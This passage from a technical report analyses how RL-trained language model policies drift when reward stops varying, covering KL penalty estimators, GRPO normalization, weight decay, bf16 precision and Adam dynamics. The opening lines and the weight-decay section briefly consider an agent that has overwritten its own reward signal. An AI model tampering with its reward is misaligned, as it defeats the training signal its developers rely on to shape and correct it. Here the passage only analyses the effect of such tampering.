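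An agent that had permanently overwritten its own reward would also return to its reference policy if it kept training under this penalty, so it would become idle only if the reference policy was idle.

The policy can stop short of the reference for two reasons. If reward is constant only over the outcomes the policy currently reaches, the pull toward the reference eventually produces worse outcomes, and the reward gradient returns. The reference may also move. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) uses a reference that slowly follows the policy, so under constant reward the two would meet somewhere between their starting points.

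### Situations the policy doesn't visit

The penalty is an average over the policy's own outputs on the training prompts, so it doesn't measure divergence on other prompts or on partial responses that the policy never generates.

For the training prompts, this gap closes by itself. Suppose the policy picks A with probability 0.999 and has also changed what it does after B. Those later choices have almost no weight in the penalty at first, because the policy almost never reaches them. But as the penalty raises B's probability back toward the reference's 40%, it also starts to correct the choices that follow B.

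Prompts outside the training set have no such guarantee. Behavior on them changes only because they share weights with the training prompts. Suppose a model has three weights, where $a+b$ is the logit for a trained behavior on mathematics prompts and $a+c$ is the logit for a similar behavior on cooking prompts. Training on both kinds of prompt moves the shared weight $a$ twice as fast as $b$ or $c$. If $a$ rises by 2, and $b$ and $c$ by 1 each, both logits end up 3 above the reference.

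Then the cooking prompts are removed from the training set and the reward becomes constant. The penalty acts only on $a+b$ and lowers each weight by 1.5, which brings the mathematics logit back to the reference. The cooking logit is still 1.5 above the reference, so the model keeps half of what it learned about cooking.

A network with billions of weights works the same way in principle. Near the reference, Zhang and Ba give the gradient of the penalty as approximately

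$$F(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $F$ is the *Fisher matrix*, which measures how strongly each combination of weights affects the probabilities of the policy's own outputs. For the two-action policy, $F$ is just $p(1-p)$. If some combination of weights has no effect on the sampled outputs, $F$ is zero in that direction and the penalty doesn't pull on it. So a policy can match its reference on every training prompt while its weights, and its behavior elsewhere, are still different.

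### Three estimates and their gradients

Computing the KL divergence over whole responses exactly would mean summing over every response the model could write. Training programs estimate it from samples instead. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, describes the three estimates that practitioners now call k1, k2 and k3. If $w = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ for a sampled output $y$, they are

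$$k_1 = -\ln w, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\ln w)^2, \qquad k_3 = w-1-\ln w.$$

k1 is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence, but it is noisy and single samples can be negative. k2 is less noisy but slightly biased. k3 is unbiased and never negative, and GRPO uses it.

Schulman presented these estimates as ways to measure KL, but many programs also put one of them in the loss and let automatic differentiation compute the gradient. The policy affects the average of an estimate through both the estimate's value for each output and how often each output comes up. Automatic differentiation follows only the first, so the resulting gradient is incomplete. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) derive the gradient that remains for each estimate.

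The reference is fixed, so the gradient of k1 for one sample is $\nabla\ln\pi(y)$. Its average is zero by the same identity that makes the plain policy gradient zero under constant reward.

For k2, the gradient for one sample is $\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\nabla\ln\pi(y)$, and the average is

$$\sum_y \nabla\pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

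This is the intended gradient. (Differentiating the logarithm as well would add $\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)$, which is zero.)

For k3, the gradient for one sample is $(1-w)\nabla\ln\pi(y)$. The 1 averages to zero, which leaves

$$-\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y) = \nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

The two policies have swapped places. The usual name for $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the penalty in the objective, is *reverse KL*, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$ is *forward KL*. (Tang and Munos use "reverse" for the second one.)

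With the policy at $p = 0.9$ and the reference at 0.6, the numbers are:

| Estimate | Value for A | Value for B | Average value | Gradient for A | Gradient for B | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.41 | −1.39 | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 1.25 | 0.16 |
| k3 | 0.07 | 1.61 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 2.70 | 0.30 |

Training subtracts these gradients, so a positive average moves $p$ back toward 0.6. The correct average gradient is 0.16. k2 gives this gradient even though its estimate of the KL is wrong. k1 estimates the KL correctly but gives the wrong gradient.

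A run with k1 in the loss can therefore have a positive $\beta$ and log an accurate KL even though the penalty doesn't pull the policy toward the reference. The penalty only adds noise, the same noise that a plain policy gradient would produce from a constant reward of $-\beta$.

If the program makes several updates from one batch, the average gradient of k1 is no longer zero after the first update, because the samples come from a slightly older policy. Minimizing k1 then lowers the probability of the sampled responses, whatever they contain.

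With k3 in the loss, the policy still returns to its reference, because forward KL is also zero only when the policies agree. Tang and Munos point out that this is an accident. The whole pull toward the reference comes from the $w-1$ term in k3, which was included only to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any number $\lambda$ leaves k3's average value correct but multiplies the pull by $\lambda$.

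Summing over the whole vocabulary avoids this choice for single tokens, but it takes considerable memory. As a compromise, Zhang and Ba propose computing the terms for the most likely tokens exactly and sampling from the rest.

### What forward and reverse KL do to a nearly certain policy

Close to the reference, the two directions hardly differ. They come apart when training has made the policy nearly certain. In the two-action policy, the slope is $p(1-p)(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for reverse KL and simply $p-q$ for forward KL, where $q = 0.6$ is the reference probability of A:

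| Probability of A | Reverse KL (k2 in the loss) | Forward KL (k3 in the loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.041 | 0.39 |
| 0.999 | 0.0065 | 0.40 |

Reverse KL weights each action by how often the policy takes it, so actions the policy has dropped add very little to the penalty. Even a policy that never picks B has a reverse KL of only $\ln(1/0.6) = 0.51$. Once $p$ is close to 1, the penalty is almost flat and barely pulls the policy back. Forward KL weights actions by how often the reference takes them, so B keeps its weight of 0.4 however rarely the policy picks it, and the penalty grows without limit as B's probability goes to zero. At $p = 0.999$, forward KL pulls the policy back about 60 times as hard, on average, as reverse KL.

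In practice, most of that force comes from rare draws of B. At $p = 0.999$, a draw of A contributes 0.0004 to the k3 gradient and a draw of B contributes about 399. Many programs clip unusually large gradients to a fixed size, which would remove most of the extra force. The k2 gradient also comes mainly from draws of B, but each one contributes only about 6. Nearly all groups of eight contain no B, so with either estimate a nearly certain policy can go many updates with almost no change.

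The same arithmetic is a reason not to apply k3 to a whole response at once. If the log-ratio summed over a response is 15, then $w$ is about $3\times10^{-7}$, and the k3 gradient $(1-w)\nabla\ln\pi(y)$ is practically the k1 gradient. Almost every sample would contribute only noise, and the pull toward the reference policy would come from extremely rare responses. GRPO avoids this by computing k3 separately for each token, where the ratios usually stay near 1.

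### Experiments on the three estimates

Two of Tang and Munos's experiments train on the penalty with no task reward, which is a case of constant reward. In the first, the policy chooses among 100 actions. The reference policy's logits are random, and the trained policy starts from those logits plus random noise. Each update uses four samples, and Tang and Munos repeated the experiment 100 times. With the k2 gradient, the KL divergence fell as intended. With k1 in the loss, it rose, which they attribute to random drift. With k3, it fell more slowly than with k2.

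Noise is probably why k3 makes slow progress even though its average pull in the table above is never weaker. Four draws out of 100 actions will often miss the actions that the policy rarely takes, and those produce most of the pull. Progress was also measured in reverse KL, which k3 doesn't minimize.

The second experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to match a 70-billion-parameter one on 7,500 mathematics prompts, again with four samples per gradient estimate and the KL penalty as the only training signal. The k2 gradient steadily reduced the KL divergence, while the k3 gradient made little progress. Of these experiments, this is the closest to a language model under constant reward, but the reference was a much larger model whose distribution was far from that of the model being trained.

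In a third experiment, the policy stayed closer to the reference, as it does in ordinary training. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the same problems with a reward for correct answers and $\beta = 0.001$. This time k2 and k3 gave about the same reward for a given distance from the reference, while with k1 the policy moved furthest for the reward it gained. All of this fits the table, which implies that the choice between k2 and k3 should matter little after a short run and much more once a policy has moved far from the reference.

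Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) found larger differences between the estimates in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*. They trained a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words all over a text instead of writing from left to right, to solve Sudoku puzzles, and their method treated the whole response as one action. With k2 in the loss, reward climbed steadily. With k1 it fluctuated and then fell to zero, and with k3 it stayed low throughout. They attribute the low reward with k3 to its exponential, which becomes unstable over a whole response. Rewards varied in these runs, so the results show how the estimates affect learning rather than where a policy drifts without reward.

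The most systematic comparison has the same limit. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with five responses per prompt and $\beta$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. With k1 in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at every $\beta$ except 0.1, and Qwen's was unstable at some values. Qwen's stable runs performed much like runs with no penalty, as expected when the penalty's average gradient is zero. Training with k3 in the loss was stable.

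Shah and colleagues also measured how far saved versions of the Qwen model had moved from the reference. Forward KL stayed lower and entropy stayed higher with k3 in the loss than with a correct reverse-KL gradient. This is expected from the two-action example, since forward KL keeps the policy from dropping actions that the reference uses. The penalty was applied only to mathematics prompts, but the pattern held on biology questions too, so at least some of the penalty's effect carried over through shared weights.

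### The penalty inside the reward

The older way to apply the penalty is to subtract $\beta$ times the estimate from each response's reward and treat the result as an ordinary score. The program doesn't differentiate the estimate at all. Its gradient is the estimate multiplied by $\nabla\ln\pi(y)$, and for k1 this is

$$\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\,\nabla\ln\pi(y),$$

the same as the gradient of k2 in the loss. So k1 gives no pull in the loss and the correct pull in the reward.

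k3 gets worse when it moves into the reward. From Shah and colleagues' derivation, its average gradient is the gradient of reverse KL minus the gradient of forward KL. At $p = 0.9$ this is $0.16-0.30 = -0.14$, which pushes the policy *away* from its reference. The table of estimates shows why. k3 is 1.61 for B and 0.07 for A, so subtracting it from the reward punishes B much more, even though B is the action the policy already picks too rarely. The push grows as the policy becomes more certain, so under constant reward a policy starting at 0.9 would move toward always picking A. In Shah and colleagues' runs, k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every value of $\beta$ on both models.

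In responses with many tokens, putting the penalty in the reward also makes each token's update depend on the divergence that comes after it, whereas a penalty in the loss usually treats each token separately. Suppose a policy matches its reference on a first choice between left and right, at 50% each, but has a KL divergence of 1 after going right and 0 after going left. A penalty in the reward shifts the first choice toward left, with a gradient of $0.25\beta$, while a token-by-token penalty doesn't change it. So with the penalty in the reward, the policy for a while avoids situations in which its behavior has changed. It also tends to end responses early, because every further token adds an expected penalty of zero or more.

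Both versions of the KL penalty lead the policy to the reference, where the divergence is zero in every state and so no state is better than another. The distinction between them changes only the path the policy takes, whereas with entropy it changed where the policy ended up.

Researchers disagree about which version works better when rewards vary. Shah and colleagues compared k1 in the reward with k3 in the loss after 250 training steps. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen trained with k1 in the reward scored 6.21% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 15.94% and 3.65%. Zhang and Ba recommend the opposite for models that write long chains of reasoning. They found that a penalty on whole responses didn't help these models, and they keep a token-level penalty in the loss.

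*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, agrees with Shah and colleagues. It calls k3 in the loss a mistake found in nearly every GRPO implementation and recommends putting k1 in the reward instead until the software libraries are fixed. Following that advice is risky with standard GRPO.

### Dividing by the spread of the group

If the penalty is already part of the reward, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation applies to it too. Yao and colleagues give the variance of the combined reward as

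$$\mathrm{Var}(r)-2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,D)+\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(D),$$

where $D$ is the log-ratio summed over a response. If every response in the group has the same task reward, the first two terms are zero. The standard deviation is then $\beta$ times the standard deviation of $D$, and the advantage of response $i$ becomes

$$A_i = \frac{-\beta\,(D_i-\bar D)}{\beta\,\mathrm{std}(D)} = -\frac{D_i-\bar D}{\mathrm{std}(D)}.$$

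The coefficient $\beta$ has dropped out.

If eight correct responses have $D$ values of 10, 11, 13, 14, 16, 17, 19 and 20, and $\beta = 0.001$, their combined rewards run from 0.990 down to 0.980, since each has a task reward of 1. The mean is 0.985 and the standard deviation is 0.0034. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.47, 1.18, 0.59, 0.29, −0.29, −0.59, −1.18 and −1.47. Without the division, they would run from 0.005 to −0.005. The division therefore makes the penalty about 300 times as strong. The squared advantages add up to eight, as they do in a group with both right and wrong answers.

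Setting $\beta$ to 0.0001 would give the same advantages. $\beta$ affects them only when the standard deviation is close to $\delta$, the tiny constant in the denominator, which here means a $\beta$ of around a millionth.

The penalty also doesn't fade as the policy approaches its reference. If $D$ ran from 0.010 to 0.020 instead, the largest advantage would still be about 1.1. On average the penalty pushes the policy toward the reference, so the end point is the same as before, but the policy gets there much faster and then jitters around it instead of settling.

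The penalty has little effect in groups whose task rewards differ. If one of the eight answers is wrong, the standard deviation is about 0.33, and the same differences in $D$ move the advantages about a hundred times less. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore concentrates the penalty on prompts that the policy always solves or always fails. When the policy has just mastered a prompt, the penalty pulls it at full strength back toward the reference model, which hadn't mastered that prompt. The pull weakens once the policy starts to fail some of the time, but by then the policy has lost part of the skill.

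The penalty may also shorten responses. $D$ tends to grow with length, because each token adds zero or more on average. If every token added 0.015, the eight responses would range from about 670 to 1,330 tokens, and shorter responses would always have higher advantages.

Yao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models, of 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters, on about 12,000 mathematics problems with five responses per prompt. Standard GRPO with the penalty in the reward collapsed on all three models, but versions with k3 in the loss or with no penalty trained normally. Yao and colleagues attribute the collapse to normalizing reward and penalty together. They don't separate groups with equal rewards from the rest, so the mechanism above is plausible but not established as the cause.

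This result is consistent with the stable runs that Shah and colleagues reported with k1 in the reward. Their main experiments used a method that subtracts the average reward of the other responses but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Some further runs used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that also omits the division. The advice to put k1 in the reward is sound for methods like these, but their experiments don't support it for GRPO with the division.

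To fix this, Yao and colleagues propose computing the advantage from the task reward alone and subtracting the penalty afterwards. Each token's advantage goes down by $\beta$ times the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. For the eight responses above, the task part is zero and the first tokens get advantages between −0.010 and −0.020, so the penalty stays as weak as $\beta$ makes it. Programs that drop zero-variance groups similarly need to check for equal rewards before subtracting the penalty. Otherwise, the eight rewards are no longer equal, and the group stays in the batch.

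## Weight decay with no reward gradient

Weight decay is so weak at the settings people use for reinforcement learning on language models that a policy under constant reward barely changes. But it can erase the policy in a small network that trains for millions of steps at a higher learning rate. The final policy depends on the network's architecture and on the values the decay shrinks the weights toward.

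### The half-life of a weight

Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced the form of decay that is now standard. Their optimizer, AdamW, follows the update rule given earlier, with decay as a separate multiplication by $1-\eta\lambda$. Once the gradients are zero and the momentum has faded, only that multiplication is left. After $n$ steps,

$$\theta_n = (1-\eta\lambda)^n\,\theta_0 \approx e^{-\eta\lambda n}\,\theta_0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\eta\lambda}$$

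is the number of steps that halves a weight. (The formula doesn't apply to an ordinary penalty on squared weights, because Adam rescales that penalty along with the gradient.)

The default settings of training libraries give very different half-lives. verl is an open-source library for training language models, and its Chinese configuration guide, *训练配置参数与指标说明*, lists AdamW with $\eta = 10^{-6}$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. Both the entropy bonus and the KL penalty are off by default, so decay is the only regularizer unless the user changes these settings. An example in NVIDIA's *nemo rl configuration* uses $\eta = 5\times10^{-6}$ and the same $\lambda$. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, the defaults are $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. According to *Straight to Zero* (2025), developers typically set $\lambda$ to 0.1 when they train language models on text.

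| Learning rate $\eta$ | Decay $\lambda$ | Example | Half-life in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.01 | verl defaults | 69 million |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 0.01 | NVIDIA example | 14 million |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | Stronger decay at the same rate as verl | 6.9 million |
| $3\times10^{-4}$ | 0.01 | Small control networks | 230,000 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.01 | PyTorch defaults | 69,000 |

Not every library follows these conventions. Decay defaults to zero in Hugging Face's transformers library, according to the forum post *AdamW Pytorch vs Huggingface*. MosaicML (2022) doesn't multiply $\lambda$ by the learning rate in its optimizer and sets the default to $10^{-5}$, which gives a half-life of 69,000 steps at any learning rate. Using PyTorch's 0.01 there would halve the weights every 69 steps.

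Reinforcement learning runs on language models are far shorter than the half-lives in the first three rows. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports runs of 150 steps, or 500 for the long ones, with verl's default $\eta$ and $\lambda$. Over 500 steps, this decay would shrink the weights by 0.0005%. For a weight of 0.02, one step of decay is about 5,000 times smaller than a full-sized Adam step.

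Even much stronger decay makes little difference if the run is short enough. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) compared $\lambda = 0$ with $\lambda = 0.1$ in small language models trained for 2,000 steps, fewer than $1/(\eta\lambda)$ for the wider models. At the best learning rate, the loss differed by at most 0.4%.

In *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained Atari agents for up to 100 million optimizer steps. At their default learning rate of $6.25\times10^{-5}$, a $\lambda$ of 0.01 would give a half-life of 1.1 million steps, so weight decay alone would halve the weights about 90 times in a run of that length.

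Weight decay also depends on what the program does with a batch of equal rewards. According to PyTorch's *AdamW* documentation, the optimizer takes its step when a gradient is zero but skips any weight that has no gradient. Decay therefore continues if the program computes a loss whose gradient is zero, and stops if the program discards the batch.

### Changes too small to store

The half-lives above assume that the computer can store such small changes. Training often uses bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit number format that keeps 8 significant binary digits. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, calculates that rounding in bf16 discards any change smaller than 1/512 of a weight, or about 0.002. One step of decay changes a weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$, which is at most 0.00001 in the table and so falls well below that threshold.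 If a program stores its weights only in bf16, every step starts again from the same rounded value, so decay has no effect however long the run lasts.

The usual remedy is to keep a *master copy* of the weights in float32, a 32-bit format in which small changes can add up. Another is to round up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) reports that bf16 weights perform nearly as well as float32 weights with random rounding. But many programs do neither. Singh examined 12 open codebases for training robot-control models, and in nine of them a default or documented recipe stored trainable weights in bf16 without a master copy.

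At verl's default settings, even float32 isn't precise enough to represent the decay factor, $1-10^{-8}$. The nearest float32 number below 1 is about $1-6\times10^{-8}$, so the factor rounds to exactly 1. Decay then leaves every weight unchanged, and the calculated half-life of 69 million steps doesn't apply. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the learning rate has to be above about $3\times10^{-6}$ for decay to change the weights.

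Even when decay changes the master copy, the change can take a long time to reach the policy, because the responses usually come from a bf16 copy. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weights in that copy stay the same from one step to the next, even while rewards vary. At $\eta\lambda = 10^{-7}$, decay alone would take 20,000 to 40,000 steps to move a weight from one bf16 value to the next.

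Measurements on finished models also suggest that decay is negligible. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after extensive reinforcement learning and found that 36.3% of its weights were unchanged in bf16. If decay had shrunk all the weights by even 1%, almost none would have stayed the same.

In some of Gao and Gao's runs, reward became constant by accident. With some mismatched rounding methods, the policy got worse until every response in every group was wrong. The gradient then fell to zero, which means no entropy or KL term was acting. All four long runs with one of these methods ended at 0% accuracy. With $\eta\lambda = 10^{-8}$, weight decay couldn't move these policies either.

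An agent that made its own reward constant under the same settings would be stuck in the same sense, and further training would not make it idle or more random.

### Where decay leads

In a plain network, decay leads to a policy with the same action probabilities in every situation. For the two-action policy, each half-life halves $\theta$, so $p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.75 after one half-life and to 0.63 after two. Unlike an entropy bonus with a plain gradient, decay doesn't start slowly when the policy is nearly certain, because it removes the same fraction of $\theta$ at every step.

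Weight decay shrinks a network's outputs faster when the network has more layers. In a network with three layers of weights and nothing else that affects scale, the outputs shrink by a factor of eight each time the weights halve. The logits approach zero and the policy becomes uniform. Some programs exempt biases, the constants that each layer adds to its output, from decay. The logits then approach the last layer's biases, so the policy ends up with the same action probabilities in every situation.

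*Normalization layers* change the effect of weight decay. They rescale their inputs to a standard size, so halving the weights in the layer directly before one leaves the output almost the same. However, later updates then have a larger effect, because a step of a given length changes the direction of a short weight vector more than that of a long one. Lyle and colleagues express this as an *effective learning rate*, which is $\eta$ divided by the length of the weight vector if the optimizer's steps have a fixed size, and $\eta$ divided by the squared length for plain gradient steps. One half-life of decay therefore roughly doubles the effective learning rate under AdamW and quadruples it under plain gradient descent.

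In ordinary training, updates increase the length of the weight vector and decay reduces it, until the two roughly balance. Constant reward removes the reward updates but not the decay, which keeps shortening the vector. *Understanding the Disharmony between Weight Normalization Family and Weight Decay* (2019) warns that the effective learning rate grows without limit as the length approaches zero, causing training to fail. A policy could therefore look unchanged through a very long period of constant reward, then change abruptly once rewards differ again.

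Studies of larger networks confirm that decay acts largely through the effective learning rate. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) turned off decay and reproduced the loss curve of a run with $\lambda = 0.1$ by adjusting only the learning rate. In deep reinforcement learning, Lyle and colleagues note that decay often badly hurts agents that choose actions by estimating future reward. They attribute this to an effective learning rate that stays too high for the agent to learn parts of those estimates. When they held the length of the weights fixed in Rainbow, an Atari agent, its scores often fell, and gradually lowering the learning rate closed the gap. None of these studies removed the training signal, so they don't measure how much decay alone degrades a trained policy.

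Normalization only partly protects language models from weight decay. Most normalize the input to each block of layers but not its output, and nothing normalizes the logits after the last layer. Halving the last layer's weights halves every logit, which has the same effect as doubling the sampling temperature. Decay also shrinks the query and key weights, which determine how much the model attends to each earlier token, so its attention becomes more even (unless the model also normalizes the queries and keys). With enough steps, a language model would therefore also drift toward giving every token equal probability.

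*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) has a much milder end point. It freezes the model's original weights $W_0$ and trains two small matrices whose product is added to them:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

In LoRA, weight decay acts only on the adapter matrices $B$ and $A$, so the policy returns to the base model. Both matrices shrink, so their product halves in $\ln 2/(2\eta\lambda)$ steps, half the time a single matrix takes. LoRA also tends to use higher learning rates, which speed up the decay. Five of the codebases that Singh examined use rates between $2\times10^{-4}$ and $5\times10^{-4}$. At $2\times10^{-4}$, with $\lambda = 0.01$, the adapter's contribution would halve in about 170,000 steps.

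Decay can also pull weights toward their initial values instead of zero:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\lambda(\theta-\theta_{\text{init}}).$$

The distance from the initial weights then halves every $\ln 2/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, and the policy returns to the initial policy. Lyle and colleagues tested this method on networks that had to keep learning new random labels for the same images, and it was among the best at preserving the ability to learn. Those networks started from random weights, so the method would return them to an untrained state, whereas it would return a language model to its state before reinforcement learning.

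Weight decay on LoRA weights, or decay toward the initial weights, brings the policy close to where a KL penalty would, but removes more of the learned behavior. In the earlier example, a KL penalty left half of what the model had learned about cooking. Both kinds of decay would remove all of it, because they act on the weights directly.

### Comparison with grokking

The best evidence that decay can remove something a network has learned comes from supervised learning. In *grokking*, a small network first memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. Its training loss is already near zero during the delay, so the situation looks similar to reinforcement learning after the reward has stopped varying.

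*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) traced this process in a network that learned modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after a division). After the network had memorized the examples, it gradually formed a *circuit*, a set of weights that together carry out a computation, which calculated the answers instead of recalling them. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the sum of squared weights dropped sharply and the memorized solution disappeared. Weight decay favored the new circuit because it solved the task with smaller weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) argued that a circuit that generalizes has this advantage only when the dataset is large enough.

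Decay can damage the useful circuit too. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studied related mathematical tasks, the general circuit lost a little accuracy at the very end of training as decay shrank the weights. When *To grok or not to grok* (2023) raised $\lambda$ to 20, networks that had learned to generalize fell back to random guessing, even on their training examples, while networks that had only memorized seemed unaffected.

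*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) proves that after memorization, training approximately minimizes the weight norm while keeping the loss at zero. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that circuits for modular addition became concentrated during the delay between memorization and generalization and changed little afterward, so decay didn't keep shrinking the circuit that the task needed.

This is a reasonable model for a reward that is constant only in the states the policy visits. In both cases, if decay damages something the task needs, performance falls and the gradient returns. The comparison suggests that a policy that always earns full reward would slowly lose learned behavior that its reward doesn't depend on, and keep the rest. If reward is constant everywhere, every setting of the weights earns the same reward, so decay pulls them all toward zero. No gradient then protects the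 useful circuit, and the networks that fell back to random guessing are the closer parallel.

Even in the first case, weight decay can do more damage in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning before a gradient counteracts it. A supervised loss rises as soon as an answer becomes slightly less likely, whereas GRPO's reward gradient stays at exactly zero until a sampled response fails.

The biggest difference is how fast the weights decay. The modular-addition network trained with $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$, which gives a half-life of about 700 steps. Its memorized solution took between six and seven half-lives to disappear. The nominal half-life at verl's defaults is 100,000 times as long. A small control network that trains for millions of steps could plausibly lose circuits as these studies describe, but a language model couldn't in a few hundred steps at typical settings.

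## How fast the policy drifts and what makes it stop

The drift times given so far for the entropy bonus and the KL penalty assume plain gradient steps, whose size is proportional to the gradient. Language-model training mostly uses Adam or AdamW, which rescale the gradient. When a weak regularizer is the only source of gradient, its steps gradually become as large as those the reward gradient used to produce, so a smaller coefficient delays the drift more than it slows it. The delay can last longer than the training run. Some training programs also adjust the coefficients in ways that stop the drift early.

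### How Adam sets the size of a step

Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced the optimizer in *Adam*. For each weight, it keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v+(1-\beta_2)g^2.$$

The weight then moves by

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}.$$

The defaults are $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. ($\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are unrelated to the KL coefficient $\beta$.) Adam also corrects both averages early in training, because they start at zero.

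In the two-action policy at $p = 0.9$, the reward gradient was 0.09. If it stays at 0.09, $m$ and $\sqrt v$ are both 0.09, and Adam moves the weight by $\eta$ per step. The regularizers' gradient was −0.00036. If Adam receives only that gradient for long enough, $m$ is −0.00036, $\sqrt v$ is 0.00036, and the weight moves by $\eta$ per step in the other direction. Multiplying every gradient by a constant multiplies $m$ and $\sqrt v$ by the same constant, which cancels in Adam's update, $\eta m/\sqrt v$.

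Plain gradient steps lack this cancellation, so a weaker gradient moves the policy more slowly. With a learning rate of 1 and a reward gap of 1, they raise $p$ from 0.6 to 0.9 in about a dozen updates, while an entropy bonus with $\tau = 0.001$ takes about 10,000 to bring it back to 0.6. Under Adam with $\eta = 0.001$, full-sized steps move $p$ the same distance in about 1,800 updates in either direction.

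### The delay before full-sized steps

The regularizer doesn't reach full-sized steps at once, because $v$ still contains the old reward gradients. Suppose the reward gradient was $R$ times as large as the regularizer's and then vanishes. In units of the regularizer's squared gradient, $t$ updates later

$$v_t = \beta_2^t R^2 + (1-\beta_2^t).$$

At first $\sqrt v$ is about $R$, so the steps are $1/R$ of full size. They reach about 70% of full size when $\beta_2^tR^2 = 1$, which happens after

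$$T = \frac{2\ln R}{-\ln\beta_2}$$

updates:

| Reward gradient compared with the regularizer's | $\beta_2 = 0.999$ | $\beta_2 = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4,600 | 90 |
| 100 times | 9,200 | 180 |
| 250 times (the two-action policy) | 11,000 | 215 |
| 1,000 times | 13,800 | 270 |
| 10,000 times | 18,400 | 360 |

Reducing the coefficient therefore mostly delays the drift, and not by much. Making $\beta$ or $\tau$ ten times smaller adds 4,600 updates to the delay with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and only 90 with $\beta_2 = 0.95$.

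In *Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observed the decay that this calculation relies on. They ran Adam on functions such as $x^4/4$, whose gradient shrinks faster than $v$ can. As predicted, each step multiplied $v$ by $\beta_2$, so $\eta/\sqrt v$ grew exponentially. The functions had one variable and no noise, so the results confirm the mechanism but not the times for a language model.

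Whether the delay ends within a run depends largely on $\beta_2$. He, Liu and colleagues trained their baseline model for 2,700 steps. If reward became constant at the start of a run of that length, with $R = 1{,}000$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the regularizer's steps would grow from 0.1% to 0.4% of full size and add up to about six full-sized steps. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, more than 2,400 of the regularizer's steps would be full-sized.

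Published recipes use different values of $\beta_2$. *AReaL-TIK* (2026), which trains models of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, sets it to 0.999. An online summary of *MiniMax-M1*, a technical report on a large reasoning model, gives 0.95. Two runs with the same $\beta$ and $\tau$ could therefore drift at very different speeds.

The times count optimizer updates, and a program may make several per batch. With four per batch, 270 updates take only 68 batches.

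### When every gradient is exactly zero

If no regularizer is in the loss, GRPO's gradient is exactly zero in a batch of zero-variance groups. Momentum still moves the policy for a short time. Suppose the gradient was steady, so that Adam was taking full-sized steps. After $t$ zero gradients, $m$ has shrunk by $\beta_1^t$ and $\sqrt v$ by $\beta_2^{t/2}$, so the remaining steps add up to

$$\eta\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\left(\frac{\beta_1}{\sqrt{\beta_2}}\right)^t = \eta\,\frac{0.9/\sqrt{0.999}}{1-0.9/\sqrt{0.999}} \approx 9\eta.$$

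With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the total coasting distance is about $12\eta$. Most real gradients are noisy, which makes the steps before the gradient reaches zero smaller and so shortens the coasting distance. If the program discards the batch and skips the optimizer step, the momentum stays in $m$ until the next update.

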